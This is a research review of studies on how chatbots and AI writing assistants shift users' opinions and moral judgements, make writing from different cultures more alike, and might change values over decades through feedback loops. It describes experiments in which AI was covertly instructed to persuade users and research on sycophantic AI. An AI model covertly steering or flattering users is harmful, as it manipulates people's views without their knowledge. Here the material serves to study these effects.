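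People moved in the same direction without detectably becoming more alike. Their rankings of the values and their written advice stayed about as varied as before. But when the researchers compared a single chatbot with the control group, they could reliably detect a change in the spread between people only if it was about a quarter or larger.

By the third dilemma, participants in the chatbot groups did become more similar to one another in one way, which was how strongly they favored some values over others. Relative to the control group, the spread in this measure narrowed by 39% of its original size. This result is hard to interpret because it became clear only after the main effect had faded, and because people in the control group grew more varied over the same period.

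How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their views shifted. Someone who is unimpressed by a chatbot's advice therefore can't assume it had no effect.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

A writing assistant suggests how to continue a sentence while someone is typing. The user doesn't have to ask it for an opinion, so any influence it has is indirect.

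*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards, 35% of those who wrote unaided said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

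The posts moved more than twice as far, by about 0.5. Some participants in a hurry probably accepted sentences they did not quite believe, since the effect on writing was largest among those who finished fastest. But participants were not mainly copying, since on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Few noticed the slant. When the suggestions matched their views, 10% said they were unbalanced, compared with 30% when the suggestions went against their views.

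Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had over 2,500 participants in two experiments and covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who did not. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, half a point would be a *d* of 0.4.

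Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that participants' attitudes shifted even though the team told some of them beforehand, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased. So telling users in Jakarta that their chatbot leans towards Swedish values probably would not protect them from its influence, though a label might still have other uses, such as helping people choose between systems.

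As Rahman and colleagues note, live suggestions in the follow-up also influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. This fits their own finding that conversation had an effect beyond that of reading. Both results suggest that taking part strengthens the influence, perhaps because people infer what they think partly from what they have just said or written.

These experiments are a better guide to how influence could work than to how large it is in practice. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. A commercial chatbot with a cultural skew is usually much less one-sided on any single question, though it may lean the same way across thousands. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic few people have entrenched views on, and measured opinions in the same session.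 The death penalty is a harder test, but an opinion about it is still an attitude rather than a value.

### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgements and did not tell the participants about this instruction. They recruited 53 people, mostly students, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler.

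After each rating, participants had a five-minute conversation in Chinese. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the score was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

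| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for more leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had at least one act in every row and returned for the follow-up. The others gave no rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Among all 47 who returned, the shift toward leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

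Moral judgements shifted by up to 1.25 points after a five-minute conversation, and the change was still there two weeks later, but the design makes it hard to tell persuasion from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who usually rates an act about 4.5 may give it a 3 one day, and will probably rate it higher the next time. The chatbot pushed low scores up and high scores down, the same directions in which regression to the mean would move them. The last row of the table can't separate the two effects, because it averages acts with high and low starting scores, and their movements towards the middle would cancel out.

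Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the acts in the last row by starting score. Within the session, neither half changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot argued about did, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, the acts that had started above 5 also fell, even though the chatbot had only discussed topics such as pets. The researchers emphasise that the lenient ratings held steady over those two weeks. But if people became more lenient about harshly judged acts without any persuasion, some of the two-week change would have happened anyway, and the study can't show how much. For the stricter judgements, the equivalent two-week comparison was not statistically significant. A repeat of the experiment could avoid the problem by randomly choosing whether the chatbot argues for leniency or strictness.

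The word "values" in the title also overstates what the study measured. Participants judged particular acts, and someone can change their mind about what a teacher did with a ruler without changing their view of authority or harm. Participants also said how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and the overall effect on those answers had disappeared two weeks later.

The study widens the evidence beyond Americans and American systems, since the participants spoke Chinese and the model was Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. But it provides no evidence about the effects of cultural skew, because the direction was set by the chatbot's instructions rather than its own leanings.

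### Open argument, and what remains months later

The best evidence on how long an effect lasts comes from experiments in open political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group tested, including world champion debaters.

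In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give more money to a charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

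About 85% of the effect faded. How much the remainder matters depends on how often people have such conversations. A two-point shift from one conversation is minor, but *Tailored to you*, discussed below, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they talk to an AI daily.

Values may not respond in the same way. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the best debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A question about how much a daughter owes her parents leaves less room for facts, or apparent facts, than a dispute over housing policy, so making many factual claims may be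 less persuasive there.

The results are mixed on whether people resist an AI whose views are far from their own. Disagreement was not much of a barrier on policy, where 48% of participants who at first opposed the position they heard supported it after talking to the AI. But in the writing experiment, people whose views differed from the assistant's accepted fewer of its suggestions. A chatbot with an individualist lean might therefore have more effect in Nigeria than in Sweden, because Nigerians' views start further from its own, or less, because Nigerians reject more of its suggestions. None of these experiments compared users across societies, and Hackenburg and colleagues worked with people in Britain.

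### Trials that last for weeks

Researchers have begun to follow people through weeks of chatbot use, but no trial of that length appears to have measured broad values. These trials have mostly measured how people feel about the chatbot and about each other.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Those whose conversations turned personal came to prefer talking to an AI about personal matters and became less inclined to turn to other people. Non-personal conversations did not have this effect. The study did not measure values, but the finding is relevant to them because a chatbot's views on family and duty are most likely to come up in personal conversations. People who take such matters to a chatbot also hear less from relatives and friends who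 might hold other views.

*Sycophantic* AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily, may push in the same direction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The researchers measured social outcomes. Because the design includes a group that used no AI, it would also suit a study of values well, with a values questionnaire added at the start and end.

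In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over repeated sessions came to feel closer to it, told it more about themselves, and saw it as more competent and useful, whichever version they used. If closeness makes people easier to influence, then single-session experiments underestimate the effect of long use. Rahman and colleagues' results count slightly against this, since liking and trust did not predict who was influenced, but ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of the effect of a year's use.

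### Do temporary shifts add up?

The long-term argument depends on whether repeated temporary shifts accumulate, which nobody seems to have tested. If a person has the same kind of conversation hundreds of times, a shift that vanishes by the next task could return and fade each time, so that frequent users are slightly more focused on achievement when they consult a chatbot and no different otherwise. The shift could also weaken as people get used to the system. Or each conversation could leave a trace too small to see in one session, and the traces could build up.

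Some evidence makes the last possibility worth taking seriously. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and over 300 rounds their own judgements became more biased. They learned this bias through repetition, but it affected a quick visual judgement that people have little reason to defend. Rahman and colleagues also cite an older experiment, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. A single session can therefore affect people's values for weeks, at least when it targets a particular value and asks people to persuade themselves.

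A proper test would randomly assign people to months of ordinary chatbot use or to none, then measure their values at least several days after their last conversation, to avoid mistaking a momentary priority for a lasting one. With a single measurement at the end, it would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.05. Measuring everyone at the start as well would reduce that number. Thousands of people willing to give up AI for months would be hard to find, and those who agreed might be unusual.

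Temporary shifts in values could also have lasting consequences without accumulating. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, the values active when someone makes a choice best predict that choice. If a conversation tips someone towards a job in another city, they will still be living there after their priorities have returned to normal. Schwartz observed that people adapt their values to their circumstances, so the move could then change their values more than the conversation did. Surveys taken after a chat would not detect these effects, and neither would most trials that ended within a year.

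The experiments on priorities, opinions and moral judgements also left out teenagers, among whom any lasting effect should be largest. All the participants were adults, and the youngest group, in Hong Kong, had an average age of almost 23.

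## Does AI make people from different cultures write and think more alike?

AI makes people's writing more alike, including the writing of people from different countries. Some evidence suggests that it makes their ideas more alike too, but hardly anyone has tested whether their values converge. Writing gets most of the attention partly because it is easy to study. Researchers have to ask people about their values, but they can compare millions of existing texts from before and after ChatGPT.

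### One writing assistant in two countries

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports the most direct test across cultures. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans, who had each lived in only one country, wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused while typing. The others wrote unaided.

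GPT-4o had no instructions to favour any culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. It made Indian suggestions only after the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts texts with similar content and wording close together. They then measured how similar every Indian text was to every American text on the same topic, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average was 0.48 for people who wrote unaided and 0.54 for people with suggestions (*d* = 0.44). Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less (*d* = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the US). These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests assume the comparisons are independent, but each text appears in many of them.

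Agarwal and his co-authors also compared the assisted texts from one country with the unaided texts from the other, because the similarity score can't show which group moved towards the other. Suggestions brought each group's writing closer to the other's unaided style, but the shift was larger for Indians (*d* = 0.22) than for Americans (*d* = 0.12).

They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an Indian or an American wrote a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians wrote 55% of the assisted emails, so always guessing "Indian" would have been almost as accurate. But there were only 118 emails in total, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

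### Is it only grammar, or only missing festivals?

Better grammar can't account for all of the convergence. Most of the Indians were writing in a second language, so the AI may have made their writing more like the Americans' just by correcting their English. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker on all the texts, with its spelling rules turned off because it treated Indian names as mistakes. The AI's suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the Americans.

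Another possibility is that the AI steered Indians away from Indian subjects. Without words like "biryani", their texts would be harder to classify even if their style hadn't changed. The researchers tested this by giving the classifier only a random part of each embedding, sometimes as few as 12 of its 3,072 numbers, reasoning that so few could hardly record a particular dish or celebrity. The classifier still did worse on the AI-assisted texts. This test is weak because embeddings spread information about a text's subject across many of their numbers, so a random handful can carry traces of it.

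The email task is a better test, since a request for leave doesn't involve a favourite dish or festival. But it is also the most formulaic of the four tasks. The model's most common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". Some of the convergence in the emails probably comes from people in both countries accepting the same office clichés.

The texts about Diwali show what can get lost. One Indian who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about lights and sweets, family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, and a time of "happiness and warmth". The second text isn't wrong, and it mentions oil lamps and fireworks, but it leaves out the worship, and much of the rest could also describe Christmas. Because different people wrote the two texts, they illustrate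 the effect but don't prove it. Similarly, in the texts about biryani, a recipe from Malabar with nutmeg and date chutney gave way to "rich flavors and spices".

The suggestions had a less clear effect on what people chose to write about. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the 36 texts Indians wrote with AI and in none of the 24 they wrote without it. Among Indians, 44% of those with AI and 54% of those without it picked an Indian public figure. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

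### Who gained more from the suggestions

Indians relied on the AI more than Americans did. They accepted 25% of its suggestions per task on average, compared with 19%, and it supplied 53% of the characters in their finished texts, compared with 42%. They also had to alter suggestions slightly more often. Their heavier use of the AI's text may partly explain why they moved further, which complicates the finding about direction.

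The suggestions saved both groups time. The average Indian text took 278 seconds without AI and 180 with it, while the average American text took 232 seconds without AI and 161 with it. The difference between the two groups' savings was not statistically significant, but Americans gained more speed per accepted suggestion, which is the basis for the study's claim that AI benefited them more.

That claim depends on an awkward measure, which divides words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. Anyone who accepts more suggestions will tend to score lower, even if each suggestion is just as useful. Agarwal and colleagues partly corrected for this by excluding texts with more than seven accepted suggestions. It is safer to say that Indians saved about as much time as Americans but let the AI write more of their text to do so.

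### Writing since 2022

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of what has happened outside the laboratory. It was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and covers more than 880,000 texts. Most are Reddit stories, American local news articles and computer science abstracts, which the researchers used to track, month by month, how widely the complexity of people's writing varied.

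After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined on Reddit, in the abstracts and in the news articles. It had already been falling in the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep, but had been rising slightly in the news articles. On Reddit and in the abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variation, but the news articles showed no reliable link. The Reddit result deserves little weight because it relies on a delay of 20 months, and the data end only two years after ChatGPT appeared.

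An experiment by the same team gives stronger evidence of causation. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50% in the cases where it fell significantly. There were exceptions, such as the abstracts becoming more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar and syntax. All three models are now old, and people today may use newer ones differently.

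None of this is direct evidence about cultures, because the researchers did not sort the texts by their authors' countries. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English* (2025) provides more direct evidence. After ChatGPT's release, scientific papers with signs of AI assistance moved closer to American scientific English than comparable papers without those signs, a difference that had not existed before. The shift was small, and papers from different countries were already very similar. Many scientists also want their papers to sound like everyone else's, and those whom reviewers used to mark down for unidiomatic English may welcome the change.

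Scientific papers were also growing more repetitive for reasons other than AI. *More of the same* (2026) found that a rising share of papers contain passages close in meaning to recent work, and treats language models as a plausible accelerator of an existing trend. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, then rose to between 0.42% and 0.45%. But the rise began in 2021, before authors had AI writing tools, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest. Some authors may now remove phrases that sound like AI. Whatever the reason for the fall, a study covering only 2020 to 2025 would have overstated AI's effect.

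### Speech

Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have also become more common in everyday speech, according to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). People don't get suggested wording as they talk, so they must have picked these words up from a chatbot or from other people who had.

Borrowed words are weak evidence of changed values, though, because someone can start saying "delve" without changing what they think about marriage or God. Accents carry more social meaning, since listeners can often recognise a speaker's region and class from them. The earlier review by Sourati and colleagues cites research in which voice assistants led people to soften their accents. But people who do this so that a voice assistant recognises their speech may still keep their accent at home.

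### Many models, similar ideas

If each chatbot produced distinct ideas, people could keep their own ideas varied by using different ones. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this by giving three standard creativity exercises to 102 people and 22 models. They limited the main comparison to seven models from different developers, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. They scored the difference between any two respondents' answers, with 0 meaning no difference.

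| Exercise | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but their answers kept repeating the same ideas. Part of the gap on the first exercise came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap narrowed to 0.708 for the models against 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be as bold and novel as possible also raised their score, but only from 0.459 to 0.576.

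The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they all received the same generic instruction to be a helpful assistant, while each person drew on different life experience. Real users give chatbots more context. The models also date from 2024. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a broader test with 25 measures, found that current models' responses are still similar in content, though worded differently. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive but not more similar to each other.

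The effect on people is smaller, as expected, because they don't simply copy what a model offers. *Does generative AI make us think alike* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. AI users' ideas, designs and texts were more alike, by *d* = 0.33 according to their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). The effect is small, but it did not appear to come from journals favouring positive results.

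The convergence was strongest when people had a defined problem to solve, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Asking a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour is more like the transport problem. These studies didn't test personal advice, but if the pattern holds there, convergence could be relatively strong.

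Ideas may converge even as wording becomes more varied. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 American university applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. In the smaller experiment with Indians and Americans, AI suggestions similarly widened the Indians' vocabulary until it matched the Americans'. Counting distinct words would therefore miss some convergence, or even make it look like growing diversity.

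The admissions study can't show how much of the change AI caused, because other things also changed for applicants in those years. For example, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions may have affected what they wrote about.

### How wide a range of claims do chatbots offer?

People also use chatbots to find things out, so what they know could narrow along with how they write. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated a score that ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

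effective number of claims = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall into one group, and the sum runs over all the groups. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, it scores 1.8, because most users would get the same claim.

Every model's claims were less varied than those from a web search. GPT-5 had the widest range of the models, with 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the top 40 Google results had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The university's account, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but these figures make it about 16% less. The method probably understates the variety in search results, though few people read 40 pages on one topic. Someone who reads only the first result may see less variety than someone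 who asks a chatbot.

The range of claims widened over successive generations of models in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest increases in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. This counts against the prediction that AI answers will keep narrowing. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the gap may be smaller now. Letting a model look up web pages before answering, as many chatbots now routinely do, also widened its range considerably. This would stop helping if the pages were mostly written by AI.

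The cultural gap is harder to close. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local-language articles more for none. This is partly unsurprising because all the questions were in English, but a student in London who asks about an event in another country's history will still tend to get the version written by English speakers. Looking up web pages helped more with American topics than with those of many other countries, partly because the researchers searched from the US.

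More variety isn't always better. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that different answers to a factual question usually mean some are wrong, while identical answers about how people live can erase those who live differently. The Copenhagen score counts false claims along with true ones. A wider range of claims about a battle's date would be a fault, though a wider range about its meaning might be an improvement.

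### From style to values

Most of these studies measured texts, some measured ideas, and none tested whether AI made people's values more alike.

| Evidence | Wording | Ideas or claims | People's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and American writers | More alike | Probably more alike | Measured, but not to test AI's effect |
| Reddit, news and abstracts | Less varied in complexity | Not measured | Not measured |
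| University applicants | More varied | More alike | Not measured |
| Experiments on creative work | Not the main measure | More alike | Not measured |
| Everyday speech | More words that ChatGPT favours | Not measured | Not measured |

Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI suggestions change people's values as well as their writing style. After the writing tasks, they gave all 118 participants a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, and Indians and Americans differed on eight of them. They used the answers to confirm that the two groups were culturally different, but didn't compare people who had received suggestions with people who hadn't. That comparison would have been a first test, although with only 24 to 36 people per group, it could have revealed only a large effect.

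Text can change without its author changing. In another part of their study, Sourati and colleagues had models polish texts by people whose age, politics and personality the researchers knew, then used software to guess those traits from the writing. After polishing, the guesses were about six percentage points less accurate, and they were skewed toward making authors look older, less empathetic and more often Democratic than they were. The polishing left most of the meaning intact by the researchers' measure, on which 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

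There are still reasons to think that style and values are connected. Some stylistic choices are ways of acting on a value. In a workplace where people show respect through formal language, a casual email to a boss is disrespectful whatever the writer feels. Agarwal and colleagues worry that Western-leaning suggestions will encourage such emails. People may also come to believe some of what they write. In the experiment on social media opinions described earlier, the AI's slant shifted people's opinions, but less than half as far as it shifted their posts. If cultural style works similarly, the convergence in people's texts is larger than any convergence in their views.

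Some of the similarity remains after people stop using AI, which is the best sign that AI affects their thinking and not just the finished text. In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled, people who had worked with AI then did a new task without it, and their ideas were still more alike. One early experiment, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), found that the boost to creativity disappeared but the similarity persisted. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because so few studies have looked for the effect. The evidence also concerns creative ideas, and people are far less attached to those than to their views on religion or family.

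AI-assisted writing could still affect culture even if it never changed how the writers think. An Indian who accepts an AI's bland description of Diwali knows what the festival means and will celebrate it as before, but a grandchild abroad who learns about Diwali from published writing will have only the description.

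## How could small influences add up over decades?

How much a small yearly influence changes a society depends mostly on what pulls people back toward their existing culture. If schools, religions and families keep teaching what they taught before, a permanent influence from AI shifts people only part of the way toward another society's culture. If those institutions change along with the people in them, the same influence can eventually close the whole gap between the two societies.

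Nobody has decades of data on AI's cultural influence, so researchers use formal models, in which they write down assumptions and work out what follows. This helps them learn which assumptions matter most, but they can't yet estimate how large the effect will be because nobody has measured the models' main inputs.

### A simple illustration

Take the two societies from the earlier example. Society A scores 2 on some value, society B scores 8, and an AI system that both of them use scores 7. Suppose that each year a society moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI and a fraction *b* of the way towards a local norm, meaning whatever its schools, religions, laws and families teach:

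next year's score = this year's score + *a* × (AI − this year's score) + *b* × (local norm − this year's score)

As a made-up example, let *a* be 0.01 and *b* be 0.04. If the local norms stay fixed at 2 and 8, society A moves from 2 to 2.05 in the first year, but the further it gets from its norm, the more strongly the norm pulls it back. At a score of 3, the two pulls are equal (0.01 × 4 = 0.04 × 1), so it stops there. Society B stops at 7.8. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4.8, which is 80% of its original size. In general, the fraction of the gap that remains is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Half of the change happens in about the first 14 years, so extrapolating from the early trend would badly overestimate the eventual effect.

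Now suppose that local norms change with people's views. Parents and teachers whose views have shifted slightly teach the next generation what they now believe, so nothing pulls people back to their original views. The gap then shrinks by 1% a year, halves in about 69 years, and keeps shrinking until both societies reach 7.

Local norms are probably neither completely fixed nor quick to change, since holy books and constitutions change slowly but do get reinterpreted. If each local norm moves 2% of the way towards its population's views every year, the gap takes about 190 years to halve. It keeps shrinking after that, so norms preserve a difference permanently only if they never move at all.

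So far we have assumed that the AI stays at 7, but developers keep retraining their systems, partly on what users write. The table shows where the two societies would be after 69 years under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Society A | Society B | Gap | Average | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms fixed, AI fixed at 7 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Gap stays at 4.8 |
| Norms follow people, AI fixed at 7 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 | Both reach 7 |
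| Norms follow people, AI retrained on the average of both societies | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | Both reach 5 |
| Norms follow people, AI retrained on text that is 80% from B | 4.4 | 7.4 | 3 | 5.9 | Both reach 6.8 |
| AI mirrors each society | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | No change |

Retraining the AI on the average removes the drift but does not slow the convergence. If most of the training text comes from society B, retraining doesn't remove much of the drift either. Only an AI that reflects each society's own values leaves the gap between societies unchanged, and it would do so by telling people what they already think.

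No experiment has measured *a*, and it would be hard to measure. If *a* is 0.01, society A moves 0.05 points in the first year. With a standard deviation of 2, that is a *d* of 0.025, half the smallest effect that the trial proposed earlier could detect. A one-year trial would therefore need four times as many people, or about 25,000 in each group. The short-term shifts described earlier are much larger, but they don't give a value for *a*, because most of them faded and *a* counts only what is left a year later. If *a* were 0.001, the gap would take almost 700 years to halve even if nothing opposed the change, and other causes of cultural change would almost certainly have a much larger effect.

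### A published version, about writing style

The closest published counterpart to this model concerns writing style rather than values. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes each writer's style as a mixture of the writer's preferred style and the AI's. The AI's share, λ, corresponds to *a*/(*a* + *b*). If every writer's preferred style stays fixed and λ is the same for everyone, the differences between writers settle at 1 − λ times their original size. When λ is 0.2, that is 80%, as in the illustration.

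Thejaswi and colleagues prove that retraining a shared AI on what people write changes the style they gather around but not how far apart they end up. Personalised AI preserves more of the difference:

remaining difference = (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ)

Here ρ is the weight each person's AI gives to that person's own writing when it updates. The rest of the weight goes to everyone's writing. If λ is 0.2 and ρ is two-thirds, 92% of the difference remains. If ρ is 1, all of it remains.

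People may also choose how much to conform. Suppose a standard style earns people some reward, but they dislike departing from their own style and value being distinguishable from others. When one person conforms, everyone else has one less distinctive writer to contrast with, but the person conforming doesn't bear that loss. If the weights on reward, dislike and distinctiveness are 3, 1 and 2, each person does best by giving up half of their distinctive style, though the group would be best off if nobody gave up any. So λ could be higher than people would collectively choose, even if each person acts sensibly.

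The proofs are sound given the assumptions, but Thejaswi and colleagues took none of their numbers from real writers, and they left out the influence of friends, reviewers and everything else people read. They also made the strong assumption that a writer's preferred style never changes. Without that assumption, a shared AI with a fixed style pulls everyone to the same point, as happened in the illustration when local norms followed the population.

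### Whose views does the AI average?

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what happens when an AI learns from the people it advises. It starts with a standard model of social learning, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of other people's, and adds an AI that averages everyone's beliefs and reports the result back.

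In this model, everyone ends up with the same belief even without the AI. Two groups that mostly listen to their own members still converge, as long as each listens to the other a little, because nobody is permanently tied to a particular belief. The AI changes which belief they converge on. The benchmark is the belief they would reach if everyone's initial information counted equally.

Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, so its fair weight is two-thirds. If the larger group supplies more than 80% of the AI's training weight, the AI always moves the final belief further from the fair result, and the effect grows as the groups mix less. Giving the smaller group extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separate. It overcorrects if they mix freely, and again makes the result less fair if they hardly mix. This matters for language models because English's share of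 web text is far larger than English speakers' share of the world's population.

The speed of retraining also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of conditions they considered, but almost none do if it updates quickly. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs it has only just influenced. This complicates efforts to prevent entrenchment, because the obvious remedy for a model that repeats outdated views is to retrain it more often.

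They also compare one global AI with separate local ones, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic. The local systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. This result follows partly from the assumptions that each local system learns only from people with first-hand information and influences those same people most. A real national chatbot may not meet either condition. As described earlier, some Chinese models express values closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents.

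Like most models in this field, this one assumes that there is a true answer to learn. Its results about how influence is distributed apply fairly well to values, but its results about how well learning works apply only if one thinks that a fair average of everyone's values is the right answer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way for small influences to build up, in which people and an AI each treat the other's repetition of their views as new evidence. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a certain policy works. The developers train the next version on many such conversations, and it tells the user the same thing. The user takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, and the developers then train on the more confident statement.

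In the mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gets a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The AI learns only from the people's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People don't talk to each other, and nobody corrects for the AI's belief already containing theirs.

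A piece of evidence reaches the AI with weight λ1 and returns to each of the *N* − 1 people with weight λ2. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies its total weight by (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2. The theorem is that beliefs settle on the truth if this factor is below 1 and lock onto a false value if it is above 1.

With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.08, the number is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64. The echoes of each piece of evidence shrink to 0.64, then 0.41, then 0.26 of its original weight, so new measurements eventually correct any early mistake. If trust rises slightly and both weights are 0.12, the number is 1.44. The echoes then grow to 1.44, 2.07 and 2.99 times the original weight, and they soon outweigh anything new that people observe, so an early mistake is never corrected.

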